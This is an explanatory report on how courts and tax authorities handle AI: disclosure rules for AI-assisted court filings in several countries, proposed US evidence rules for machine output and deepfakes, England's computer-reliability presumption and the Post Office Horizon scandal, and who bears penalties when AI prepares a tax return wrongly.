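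The Council proposes no new rule for statements of case (English pleadings, such as a claim or a defence) or skeleton arguments (the written outlines that lawyers give the judge before a hearing), as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. English lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court, and a lawyer who cites invented cases can face a costs order, referral to a regulator or, in serious cases, contempt proceedings. The Council worries that requiring any statement beyond an acceptance of responsibility would raise more questions for the court and cause delay. As AI becomes part of ordinary legal software, it may also become difficult to say when a lawyer has used it.

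The Council would be much stricter about witness statements for trial. The lawyer would have to declare that AI was not used to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence. Using AI for transcription would still be allowed. English rules require a statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable, and the Council sees a risk that AI-assisted statements will mislead unless someone keeps a record of the interview. Statements for earlier stages of a case would need only the name of a responsible lawyer.

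It makes sense to treat evidence differently from argument. If an AI system misstates a precedent in a skeleton argument, the judge or the other side can look the case up. But if it changes "I think the van was blue" to "the van was blue" in a witness statement, only the witness knows how sure she was, and she may not notice the change when she signs.

However, the proposal is stricter about AI than about lawyers. In most English civil courts, lawyers do not currently have to declare how they prepared a witness statement. Under the proposal, a solicitor would have to declare that AI had not strengthened the evidence, but not that she hadn't strengthened it herself. The specialist Business and Property Courts already require the lawyer to certify how a trial statement was prepared. Extending that requirement to other courts would address both risks, but the Council considered this outside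 its remit.

Experts would have to explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription, and identify the tools. They could still include AI-generated material, because an expert's method can be examined in a way that a witness's memory cannot. The Council cites a survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20% said they had used AI in that role. In the United States, a magistrate judge in Connecticut went further in May 2026 and ordered a plaintiff to produce the prompts its expert had used. The district court stayed the order while it considered an objection, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026).

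The Council is less sure that every declaration should name the tool. Naming it would be more transparent and might show that the lawyer had used a recognised, trusted system. But it might also suggest that the tool, not the lawyer, is responsible for the content, which the Council wants to avoid. Gonzalez's order guards against this by warning that using AI will not excuse misconduct. Still, if a certificate begins by naming a program, readers may judge the document by the program's reputation, when they need to know whether the lawyer checked it.

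### New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, had already gone further than the English proposals. Under its practice note SC Gen 23 of January 2025, every affidavit and witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. The English proposal for trial statements is similar, but the New South Wales rule also covers statements for earlier stages. A party can ask permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit, but only in exceptional cases and after giving details of the proposed use.

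In New South Wales, an author who has used AI to prepare written submissions must verify, in the submissions themselves, that all the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. Naming a responsible lawyer does not satisfy this requirement. Experts there need the court's permission before they use generative AI to draft any part of a report, whereas an expert in England could use it without permission and explain that use afterwards.

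Singapore's courts may ask a filer to declare that she has followed their guidance on AI, but they do not require a statement up front. A judge with doubts about a particular document can therefore ask about it without creating extra paperwork for everyone else.

### People without lawyers

All these systems work best when a lawyer signs, because lawyers can lose their licence, have access to legal databases and are trained to tell whether a case supports an argument. The English proposal for pleadings depends almost entirely on the lawyer and has no obvious equivalent for someone who files without one.

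The Civil Justice Council left unrepresented litigants out of its proposals. It recognised that AI can help them get access to justice and did not want to discourage them from using it. It also expected many of them to use AI without appreciating the risks. A declaration might alert the judge that a document could contain fictitious material, but litigants might ignore a requirement to make one. The Council reached no conclusion and suggested that a further report might be worthwhile.

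Disclosure is arguably most useful when litigants represent themselves, because no professional is responsible for the document. Yet these litigants are the least likely to have heard of the rule. Official guidance to English judges acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have, and that they rarely have the skills to verify its answers. The guidance suggests that a judge who suspects AI use should ask about it, find out what checks were made, and explain that the litigant is responsible for what is filed.

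American courts mostly apply the same rule to lawyers and unrepresented parties. The Florida, Connecticut and Tenth Circuit rules cover unrepresented parties, as do the orders of Gonzalez and Robertson, although Robertson says he will judge their compliance by the standards the law sets for such parties. There is a good reason not to exempt them, because the opposing side has to spend money trying to find a fake case whoever cited it.

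A certificate is useful only if the person signing it can do what it describes. Someone without legal training can usually check whether a case exists by searching a free online database. He may be unable to tell whether it supports his argument, since that can depend on which court decided it, whether a later court overruled it and which parts of the opinion are binding. He could honestly sign Florida's certificate after an afternoon's work, but under the Tenth Circuit's version he would have to vouch for a legal judgment. He might then have to choose between signing something he can't be sure of and giving up the only help he can afford.

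The penalties also affect an unrepresented litigant differently. A judge can fine a lawyer, and refer her to a disciplinary body that may suspend her, without affecting her client's case. He has no licence to suspend and may have no money to pay a fine, so the remaining sanctions mostly affect his case. Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, the court can treat an issue as waived because of one bad citation, even if the litigant would have won on that issue.

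## When do courts accept a machine's output as evidence?

A judge can look up a citation she doubts, but she can't check a facial recognition match or a machine's estimate of lost profits that way. US federal courts test such output closely if an expert witness relies on it, but may hardly test it if no expert appears. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, and for years the Post Office used faulty computer records to convict innocent people.

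### The gap between Rule 702 and Rule 902(13)

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what a jury in a US federal court may hear. Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert's opinion, called the proponent, must show it is more likely than not that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

If an expert relied on AI, the judge examines the AI as well. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected examples for its May meeting. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware found a damages calculation unreliable because the expert could not explain how a commercial tool had scored the importance of the patents. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state court rejected the figures of an expert who had checked them with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The court tried Copilot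 itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt.

When a party offers a machine's output without an expert, the main hurdle is authentication under Rule 901. The party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the output is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) allows the party to do this with evidence that the system "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can provide that evidence in a written certificate instead of testifying.

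Even with a certificate, the other side can object that the output is unreliable, but it is unclear which rule would support the objection. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the committee's chair, writes that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" when output is introduced by certificate or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". A party with an unreliable AI tool could therefore do better by not calling an expert.

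*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little authentication can require. A woman who suspected that someone was stealing her mail put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and followed it to Gafford's home. She could not explain how an AirTag works, but she had mailed one to her brother and tracked it until it arrived. The appeals court held that this was enough. That was sensible for a familiar device that reports a location, but a court could learn almost nothing from one correct answer about how often a facial recognition system picks the wrong person.

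Other judges demand more. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages with a certificate that someone had copied the files from an "electronic storage medium". The defence experts thought AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without further proof, because the certificate did not establish the data's origins or reliability. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, thinks it risky to depend on such rulings. He argues that authentication is not really about reliability, and that no rule requires all evidence to be reliable.

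### Why the hearsay rule and cross-examination do not help

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that its content is true. US courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The usual remedy is to call the speaker as a witness, which would not work for a machine. The federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by people.

A criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him is similarly limited, because he may have nobody to confront if software replaces a human analyst. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court applied that right to an expert who told the jury what an absent drug analyst had reported.

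An opposing party can question the system's operator, which may reveal that she uploaded the wrong photograph but not that the system learned the wrong pattern in training. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes an article in which the law professors Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito describe a system that was trained to identify horses in photographs but was actually detecting a copyright tag that appeared only in the horse pictures. An operator who had seen it succeed hundreds of times would have vouched for it sincerely. Finding the fault required showing the system a horse without the tag, so an opponent may gain more from access to the system than from questioning a witness.

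### Rule 707, from publication to delay

The committee began studying AI in 2023 and published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. That version held "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to the four requirements of Rule 702 if a witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments."

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, Furman counts 27 that supported the rule with changes, 27 that opposed it and 3 that supported it outright.

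Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Above the Law, a legal news site, pointed out that a calculator and a computer running a spreadsheet are both machines. The rule would have covered only output equivalent to expert opinion, which weakens this objection, but lawyers would still have had to argue over which output qualified and which instruments were simple. Andrea Roth, whose *Machine Testimony* described witnesses who merely relay a machine's claim, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

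Another objection, from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), was that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others worried that it would let parties introduce AI evidence without a human expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, and *Gafford* supports her. Describing this option in a rule could lead more parties to use it, but the rule would also set conditions that do not clearly exist now.

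The dispute over whether parties are already offering AI evidence without an expert is harder to settle. The Justice Department says the problem has yet to appear in court, and that judges can already insist on an expert. Federal public defenders say they are seeing such evidence now. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also consider the problem current, especially in criminal cases, and the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony. Reported decisions can't resolve the dispute, since most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, which may come before any judge has examined the software.

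Some lawyers wanted separate standards for machine output. One submission in the January hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that judges would otherwise have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of models and algorithms. Capra answered that, with separate standards, the same output would face one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did.

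On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It kept a rewritten version for further study and planned to consult technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

### What the May 2026 redraft would require

The redraft covers "a product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human. For example, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool's inference from that copy about who was working with whom should face a different test.

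Clause (a) repeats the four requirements of Rule 702. A tool can use reliable methods and still fail the requirement that they be reliably applied to the case, for example if its makers tested it on clear daytime video and the police used it on a blurred night-time recording. Under a draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party can access it. They should also consider what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce the output.

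Under clause (b), the proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. "In exceptional circumstances," the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, which compare a system's answers with known correct ones. The committee chose this wording over two stricter versions, one that always required an expert to establish reliability and another that also required an expert at trial. Roth understood "provide" to allow a written statement, so the jury might never see the expert. The draft note therefore suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

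When nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable, according to the note. But an expert may overcome the problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing that it has a low error rate. The committee's papers include a comparison by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether a passenger should trust an untried aircraft that comes with a detailed explanation of its safety or one that has no explanation but has completed 100 safe flights. Most people would board the second. Its record is reassuring because the next flight will resemble the earlier ones, but in court someone has to show that the case resembles the tests used to measure the system's error rate.

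An AI system could report its own error rate, but a court would have to check that report against cases with known answers, because the report would also be machine output. Some commenters suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make a strict requirement for an expert obsolete. When the court in *Weber* asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, it replied that experts should always verify them.

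Clause (c) allows the evidence only if the party offering it gives reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, since a defendant may not know before trial that he will need an expert. Clause (d) exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Courts already accept distances from Google Maps this way. The Justice Department thinks judges would apply the exemption too inconsistently to protect other trusted technology.

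Clause (e) uses the definition of AI in a 2020 federal statute, which covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This excludes calculators and fax machines but arguably includes a spreadsheet that forecasts sales, because it makes predictions. The Justice Department also told the committee that many tools used in court mix AI with other technology.

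### Fabricated recordings and the autumn symposium

Rule 707 concerns output that everyone agrees came from a machine. A deepfake is a fabricated recording or image that someone passes off as genuine, so the dispute is over its authenticity, which falls under Rule 901. The standard under Rule 901 is currently low. A witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough to get it before a jury, even though a good fake would show the same faces.

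Under the committee's draft Rule 901(c), the opponent would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had used generative AI to fabricate the item. The proponent would then have to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how an opponent could produce evidence of fabrication if the fakes are undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty but suggested that other signs might help, such as which device the file came from. An innocent person without access to that device could still struggle to show that the item was fake.

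Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. OpenAI and Meta have nonetheless warned that deepfakes could become a growing problem for US courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

The committee scheduled a symposium on both drafts for its October 2026 meeting in Boston. The advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, urged the committee to ask whether AI evidence that passes the judge's test can be properly challenged at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The rules now look less likely to go ahead. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the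 slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. Neither draft is law, so federal judges must still apply the existing rules.

### England's presumption and the Post Office

England once required proof that a computer had been working. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors using a computer record had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Non-technical evidence could be enough. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence about the shop's tills.

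In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the requirement was becoming harder to meet as computers grew more complex, and that it didn't address a common source of error, people entering the wrong data. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000. Courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant must find and produce such evidence before the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

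The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that a branch had less cash than it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 for a theft of about £74,000 that she did not commit.

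In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in 2021. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute, and Scotland passed its own act.

The presumption was one of several causes. In *Hamilton* the court blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate properly and for withholding what it knew about Horizon's faults. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Section 69 might not have protected the others, since the House of Lords had required little proof in *Shephard* that a computer was working properly. But the presumption left the search for evidence of faults to the sub-postmasters, who were least able to carry it out because Fujitsu held the records of known errors and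 they could see only that money was missing.

To address this imbalance, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed in 2020 that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and how its operator managed them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed that any change should not cover material that a device merely records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, so it faced much the same problem of definition as the American committee. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed in April 2025.

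The American redraft would probably not have helped the sub-postmasters. Horizon added up transactions and made no predictions, so it would likely fall outside the redraft's definition of AI. The broader 2025 version might not have applied either, because a branch balance is not obviously an expert opinion.

### A facial recognition match under the redraft

Suppose a shop camera records a robbery. A police officer uploads a still to a facial recognition system, which returns a photograph of a man named Cole. At Cole's trial, the officer testifies about the match but can't explain how the system works. Under the existing rules, one judge might admit her evidence, following the reasoning in *Gafford*, while another might demand more, as the judge did in *Gogic*.

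Under the redraft, the match would count as a product of AI, and a human examiner who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. The match could plausibly help the jury, but the prosecution would also have to show that the image was clear enough and the database suitable. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a Missouri man sued after police arrested and jailed him largely because of a wrong match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour whom police had ticketed for traffic violations. Such a database would not include a robber who had never had a ticket, but a search could still match the image to someone else.

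The prosecution would next need evidence of how often the system makes mistakes. If it wrongly matched two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches on average. Even if the system also found the robber, only about one match in eleven would be right. If his photograph was not in the database, every match would be wrong. The officer knows none of these figures, and the general error rate might not hold for a blurred image or for people of Cole's age and ethnicity. She may also not know whether she used the system the way its developers tested it.

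She therefore can't satisfy clause (b). The prosecution would have to provide an expert or persuade the judge that the circumstances were exceptional. A published test with a low error rate would not establish reliability for a still from a shop camera if the testers used clear portraits. Without better proof, the judge should exclude the match.

That would not stop the police from using the match to find Cole, since the rule governs evidence at trial. They could show the shopkeeper a line-up that included his photograph. If she picked him out, prosecutors could call her as an eyewitness without offering the match as evidence. The redraft would not apply to her testimony, even though the police would not have shown her Cole's face without the machine.

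## Who answers for a tax return prepared by AI?

A judge can keep a machine's output from the jury until someone shows that it is reliable, but the IRS often pays a refund before anyone has checked the deductions behind it. The IRS therefore relies on finding the responsible person afterwards. The taxpayer owes any tax left unpaid because of a wrong deduction, even if an AI system made the mistake. Who pays a penalty is less settled, and depends largely on whether a paid human preparer signed the return.

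### What electronic acceptance checks

Suppose Tara Black, the IRS's test taxpayer, also put $5,000 into a Roth IRA in 2025. People fund this type of retirement account with money they have already paid tax on, so she can't deduct the contribution. An AI system treats it as a contribution to a traditional IRA, which is often deductible, and deducts the $5,000. If Tara's top tax rate is 12%, the error understates her tax by $600.

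Tara still has to sign the return. If she files it herself, she picks a five-digit PIN and proves who she is with a figure from last year's return, usually her adjusted gross income. If a firm files for her, it keeps her signed authorisation, Form 8879, and sends it to the IRS only on request. Either way, she signs under penalty of perjury. An AI agent with a copy of last year's return would also have that figure, so the PIN is poor evidence that Tara entered it herself.

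The software company then sends the return to the IRS's e-file system. If the system accepts it, the data move into the agency's internal systems, and the state tax agency can download any accompanying state return, according to ETAAC's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026). ETAAC is the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the IRS.

The automated checks test, among other things, whether the name matches the Social Security number, whether the required forms are there, and whether someone has already filed under that number. Nothing on Tara's return shows that her account was a Roth, so the system accepts the return. The company that holds the account won't report her contribution to the IRS until about the end of May, and by then she will probably have spent the refund.

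Electronic acceptance therefore means only that a return passed checks of format and identity, and passing them doesn't reliably establish who filed it. An industry and government group that shares information about tax fraud, quoted by ETAAC, warned that a criminal's return "often looks identical to the real taxpayer's return". If a thief files under Tara's number before she does, the system may accept his return, and it will then reject hers as a duplicate.

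The IRS runs separate fraud filters before it pays refunds. About 54% of the returns they stopped, nearly 1.3 million, turned out to be legitimate. In fiscal year 2024, identity theft victims waited an average of 676 days for a resolution. Some taxpayers file under their own names but inflate the tax withheld from their pay, often by copying a template from social media. Those returns can pass the e-file system's checks.

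Rejection doesn't prove that a return is wrong, either. Paid preparers who file on paper must explain why, and in 2025 about 69,000 of the reasons they gave, or 10%, were that the IRS had rejected the electronic version and they could not resolve the problem. According to 2022 figures, an electronic return cost the IRS $0.28 to process and a paper one $7.33, so the agency has good reason to keep the first check automatic. But acceptance is a bad target for an AI agent, because an agent that kept changing entries until the return was accepted might make it less accurate.

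### Who counts as a preparer

US tax law defines a tax return preparer as a person who prepares all or a substantial part of a return for pay, or who employs others to do so. Tara's brother is not a preparer if he fills in her return for free, but a neighbour who charges her $50 to run her papers through a chatbot is one, even if the chatbot does all the work.

Anyone paid to prepare or help prepare a federal return needs a preparer tax identification number (PTIN), which costs $18.75 for 2026 and expires each December, according to the IRS. The preparer must sign the return and include the number, which identifies her but isn't evidence that she knows tax law. According to ETAAC, paid preparers file most individual returns, and most of those preparers have no professional credential. Many have no formal training.

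Under section 6694 of the Internal Revenue Code, a preparer can herself be penalized for taking an unreasonable position that understates the tax, if she knew or should have known of it. The penalty is $1,000 or half of what she earned from the return, whichever is greater. If she acted willfully or recklessly, it is the greater of $5,000 or 75% of what she earned. She can generally rely on what her client tells her, but she has to ask questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete. The penalty for leaving off her signature or preparer tax identification number (PTIN) is much smaller.

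An AI system is not a person, so it can't be a preparer or hold a PTIN. The company that sells it might qualify as a preparer. The Code excludes anyone who supplies only typing, copying or other mechanical help, but in 1985 the IRS ruled that some suppliers of computerised tax preparation were preparers because their programs made substantive decisions about the tax. On that reasoning, a company that charges for turning W-2s into a finished Form 1040 looks rather like a preparer, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot does not, because its customers pay for a service with many other uses. In practice, people who use consumer tax software file their returns as self-prepared.

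A "ghost preparer" takes money to prepare a return but leaves his name off it, so to the IRS it looks like the taxpayer prepared it himself. AI probably makes it easier to become a ghost preparer, because he no longer needs to know how to fill in a return.

### Circular 230 and the June 2026 alert

The Treasury's conduct rules for tax professionals, known as Circular 230, apply to people who practise before the IRS. These are mainly lawyers, certified public accountants (CPAs) and enrolled agents, who are tax specialists licensed by the IRS. The agency can censure, suspend or fine them, or bar them from representing clients.

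These rules don't cover most paid preparers. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that preparing returns is not practice before the Treasury, because a preparer has no authority to bind the taxpayer and so does not represent her. The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the Line* (2026) repeats the distinction for people entering the profession. An unlicensed preparer can join a voluntary programme that subjects him to Circular 230's duties in exchange for a limited right to represent clients when the IRS examines returns he prepared and signed.

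On 24 June 2026 the same office issued Alert 2026-19, its first guidelines on responsible AI use in federal tax practice. The alert created no new duties, and practitioners remain fully responsible for work they produce with AI. They must verify the facts, citations and calculations. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that the office called AI "a powerful tool, not a substitute for professional judgment".

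The alert applies the existing rules to AI one at a time, and Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes it at length. Competence now includes understanding how an AI system produces content and where it may go wrong. The heads of a firm must have procedures for training staff, vetting outside tools and monitoring accuracy, and the office can discipline them for recklessly failing to do so. Practitioners may put client data only into secure, firm-approved tools, because unauthorised disclosure of tax return information can be a crime.

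Under the guidance on fees, an accountant whose AI tool saves three hours of drafting can't bill for those hours, and the office expects her to credit the saving to the client. She can still bill for the hour she spends checking the result, so a firm that charges by the hour has some reason to check properly. A firm that charges a flat fee per return has a reason to check less, because checking takes staff time without raising the fee.

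The alert is harder to apply to tools that nobody can fully explain. Written tax advice must not be based on unreasonable reliance, and the office warned that relying on an opaque AI system "may be unreasonable". Taken literally, this warning could rule out most current systems. But the office also described AI drafts as a starting point for thorough review, so it is sensible to read the alert as allowing a practitioner to use an opaque system if she checks its conclusions against the law herself.

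The larger weakness is that a CPA who signs an unchecked AI return risks professional discipline, while an unlicensed preparer who does the same does not. The IRS announced in June that it would merge the Office of Professional Responsibility with the office that issues PTINs. A single office would then handle both groups, but after *Loving*, it would probably take an act of Congress to hold them to the same rules.

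### Tara uses a chatbot

Suppose first that Tara asked a general-purpose chatbot to prepare her return and filed it herself. She owes the $600 plus interest. She may also owe the accuracy-related penalty, which is 20% of the underpayment, or $120.

The IRS can impose this penalty for a substantial understatement, which for an individual normally means more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax. Tara's error is far too small to qualify, so the agency would have to show that she was negligent. She can still avoid the penalty if she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Her obvious defense would be that she trusted the chatbot.

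Taxpayers have tried for years to avoid penalties by blaming ordinary tax software, usually without success. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), a woman with a real estate business had used TurboTax and repeatedly confused capital losses with ordinary business expenses. Judge Wherry of the US Tax Court accepted that she made her mistakes in good faith, but upheld penalties of $1,013.80 and $867.80 for two tax years. He found that the software had no flaw and quoted an earlier case: "Tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs into it."

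Judges have reused that line many times. The U.S. Tax Court used it in *Morales v. Commissioner* (2012), where a couple blamed TurboTax for a homebuyer credit they should not have claimed. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* describes a 2017 case about an unsupported loss deduction in which the line appears again.

Whether *Lam* applies to Tara depends on what she typed. If she wrote only that she had put $5,000 into "a retirement account", the chatbot lacked a fact that she could have supplied, and she is in much the same position as Lam. If she wrote "Roth IRA" and the chatbot deducted the money anyway, it made the error despite having the correct information, which *Lam* does not squarely cover.

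A 2022 ruling held a couple responsible for an error in a tax return they had prepared with software. Candice Busch entered mortgage interest of $21,201.25 into a program that, according to her and her husband, did not accept cents. The return showed a deduction of $2,120,125, and the couple got back all the federal income tax withheld from their wages for the year. They called it an honest mistake. Carluzzo (2022), in *Candice L. Busch et al. v. Commissioner*, agreed that honest mistakes happen but said the couple's mistake was failing to review the return before filing it. He thought "as little as a quick glance" would probably have caught the error. The decision is not a precedent, but Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest* places it in a line of cases holding that using tax software is not in itself a defence.

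Tara would not have caught the error at a glance, because a $5,000 IRA deduction looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the rule. But the rule is easy to find. In *Lam*, the IRS argued that the couple had not read any instructions or visited its website, and a court would probably uphold Tara's penalty if she did no more than they did.

Tara's best hope is to show that she tried to work out the right tax. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court excused a taxpayer whose data-entry error had kept his software from reporting some income properly. According to Wood LLP's *No More Laughing*, the court treated his effort as the most important factor but called the facts unique. Tara's chat log could help her if it shows that she asked whether Roth contributions were deductible and opened the IRS page the chatbot cited. It could also hurt her case just as much if the chatbot had told her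 to check with a professional and she ignored it.

The Tax Court does not seem to have ruled yet on a return prepared by a chatbot. Its AI cases have involved invented citations. In a February 2026 case, a lawyer cited three apparently fictitious decisions but was not sanctioned, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *Tax Court Chides Attorney for Apparent AI-Generated Case Cites* (2026). More than three-quarters of the court's cases involve people without lawyers. Judge Mark Holmes said that the court wants to "proceed gingerly" with them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* (2026). His comment concerned court filings, and nothing suggests that the court will be more lenient about returns.

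### Tara buys a product with an accuracy guarantee

In June 2026 the company Magnetic launched an AI agent that it says can do nearly all the work of preparing a Form 1040, including parts that call for judgment about context. The agent comes with an accuracy guarantee for all returns (Gaetano, 2026, *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*). Suppose Tara uses a consumer product with a similar guarantee, and it makes the same mistake.

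Tara still owes the $600 in tax and the interest, and the IRS can still seek the $120 penalty from her, because the guarantee is a contract only between her and the company. Guarantees on consumer tax software typically reimburse penalties and interest caused by the software's errors, but not the tax. If Tara ticked the wrong box for her type of account, she would probably get nothing.

Tara might have a better defence if she pays for a guaranteed product than if she uses a chatbot. According to an old post on TaxProf Blog, a site for tax academics, taxpayers who rely on an accountant or lawyer can often avoid penalties, but software does not count as a professional adviser. Treasury regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion "of a person" other than the taxpayer. Tax law treats a company as a person, though not a chatbot, so Tara could argue that a company which charges her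 to prepare a return and vouches for the result has given her its conclusion. Mock and Shurtz, in *The TurboTax Defense*, complain that the courts missed an opportunity to say when reliance on tax software is justified, and want the Treasury to issue detailed rules.

The guarantee is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. If one return in a hundred contained Tara's error, reimbursing the penalties would cost the company an average of $1.20 per return, so it could afford the guarantee without being very accurate. Published error rates on returns like Tara's would give her a much better reason to trust the company.

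The IRS might pursue the company as a preparer, and then the $1,000 penalty could apply. The IRS would have to show that the company knew or should have known of the deduction, which is hard when no employee saw the return. The IRS would have a stronger case if customers had already complained that the product mixed up the two kinds of account.

### Tara's accountant signs

Now suppose Tara hires a CPA for $400 and gives her a statement that clearly shows a Roth IRA. The CPA's AI tool deducts the contribution, and the CPA signs the return as preparer without noticing the mistake. Tara still owes the $600 and interest, but this time she probably owes no penalty.

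The Tax Court generally asks whether the adviser was competent, whether the taxpayer gave her the necessary and accurate information, and whether the taxpayer actually relied on her judgment in good faith. Tara seems to meet this test. In February 2026 the court excused a taxpayer who had relied on a consulting firm's advice about a complicated research credit, according to Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026). In August it excused a wife who had signed joint returns prepared by her husband, an IRS employee whose job was examining returns, according to Freeman Law's *Tax Court in Brief* (2026). But Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* describes a 2025 case in which the court upheld penalties against taxpayers with unreported dividends and disallowed deductions, who had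 hired a professional but failed to show that they relied on the professional sufficiently.

The CPA is in more trouble than Tara. She had the statement and should have known that the deduction was wrong. The preparer penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half her fee, which is $200, so she would owe $1,000. Blaming the AI tool is unlikely to help, because verifying its calculations was her job. The Office of Professional Responsibility could also discipline her, although she would be unlikely to lose the right to practise over a single $600 error. An unlicensed preparer who made the same mistake could face the $1,000 penalty but not discipline by the Office.

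So the same AI error could cost Tara $120 if a chatbot made it and nothing if her accountant passed it on. One explanation is that when Tara is excused for trusting her accountant, somebody else is still answerable, but if a court excused her for trusting a chatbot, there might be nobody left to penalise. Her failure to check the chatbot's work explains the difference less well. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court protected people who rely on accountants because most taxpayers can't spot errors in professional tax advice, and they are no better at spotting a chatbot's errors.

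That is a decent argument for the present rule, but the burden falls on people who can't afford an accountant. Treating companies that sell AI tax preparation as preparers would ease the conflict. Courts could then be more forgiving towards those companies' customers, because the IRS would have someone else to pursue. General-purpose chatbots would remain a problem.

### What the advisory committee wants

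The committee made 18 recommendations in June 2026, six of them to Congress, according to the IRS's *Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee 2026 Annual Report includes recommendations to Congress* (2026). Its main proposal on preparers would close the gap left by *Loving* by having Congress let the IRS set minimum standards for all paid preparers. These could include a background check, required education and a basic competency exam every year. An exam would be useful even if AI did most of the preparation, because catching Tara's error requires knowing the difference between a Roth IRA and a traditional one.

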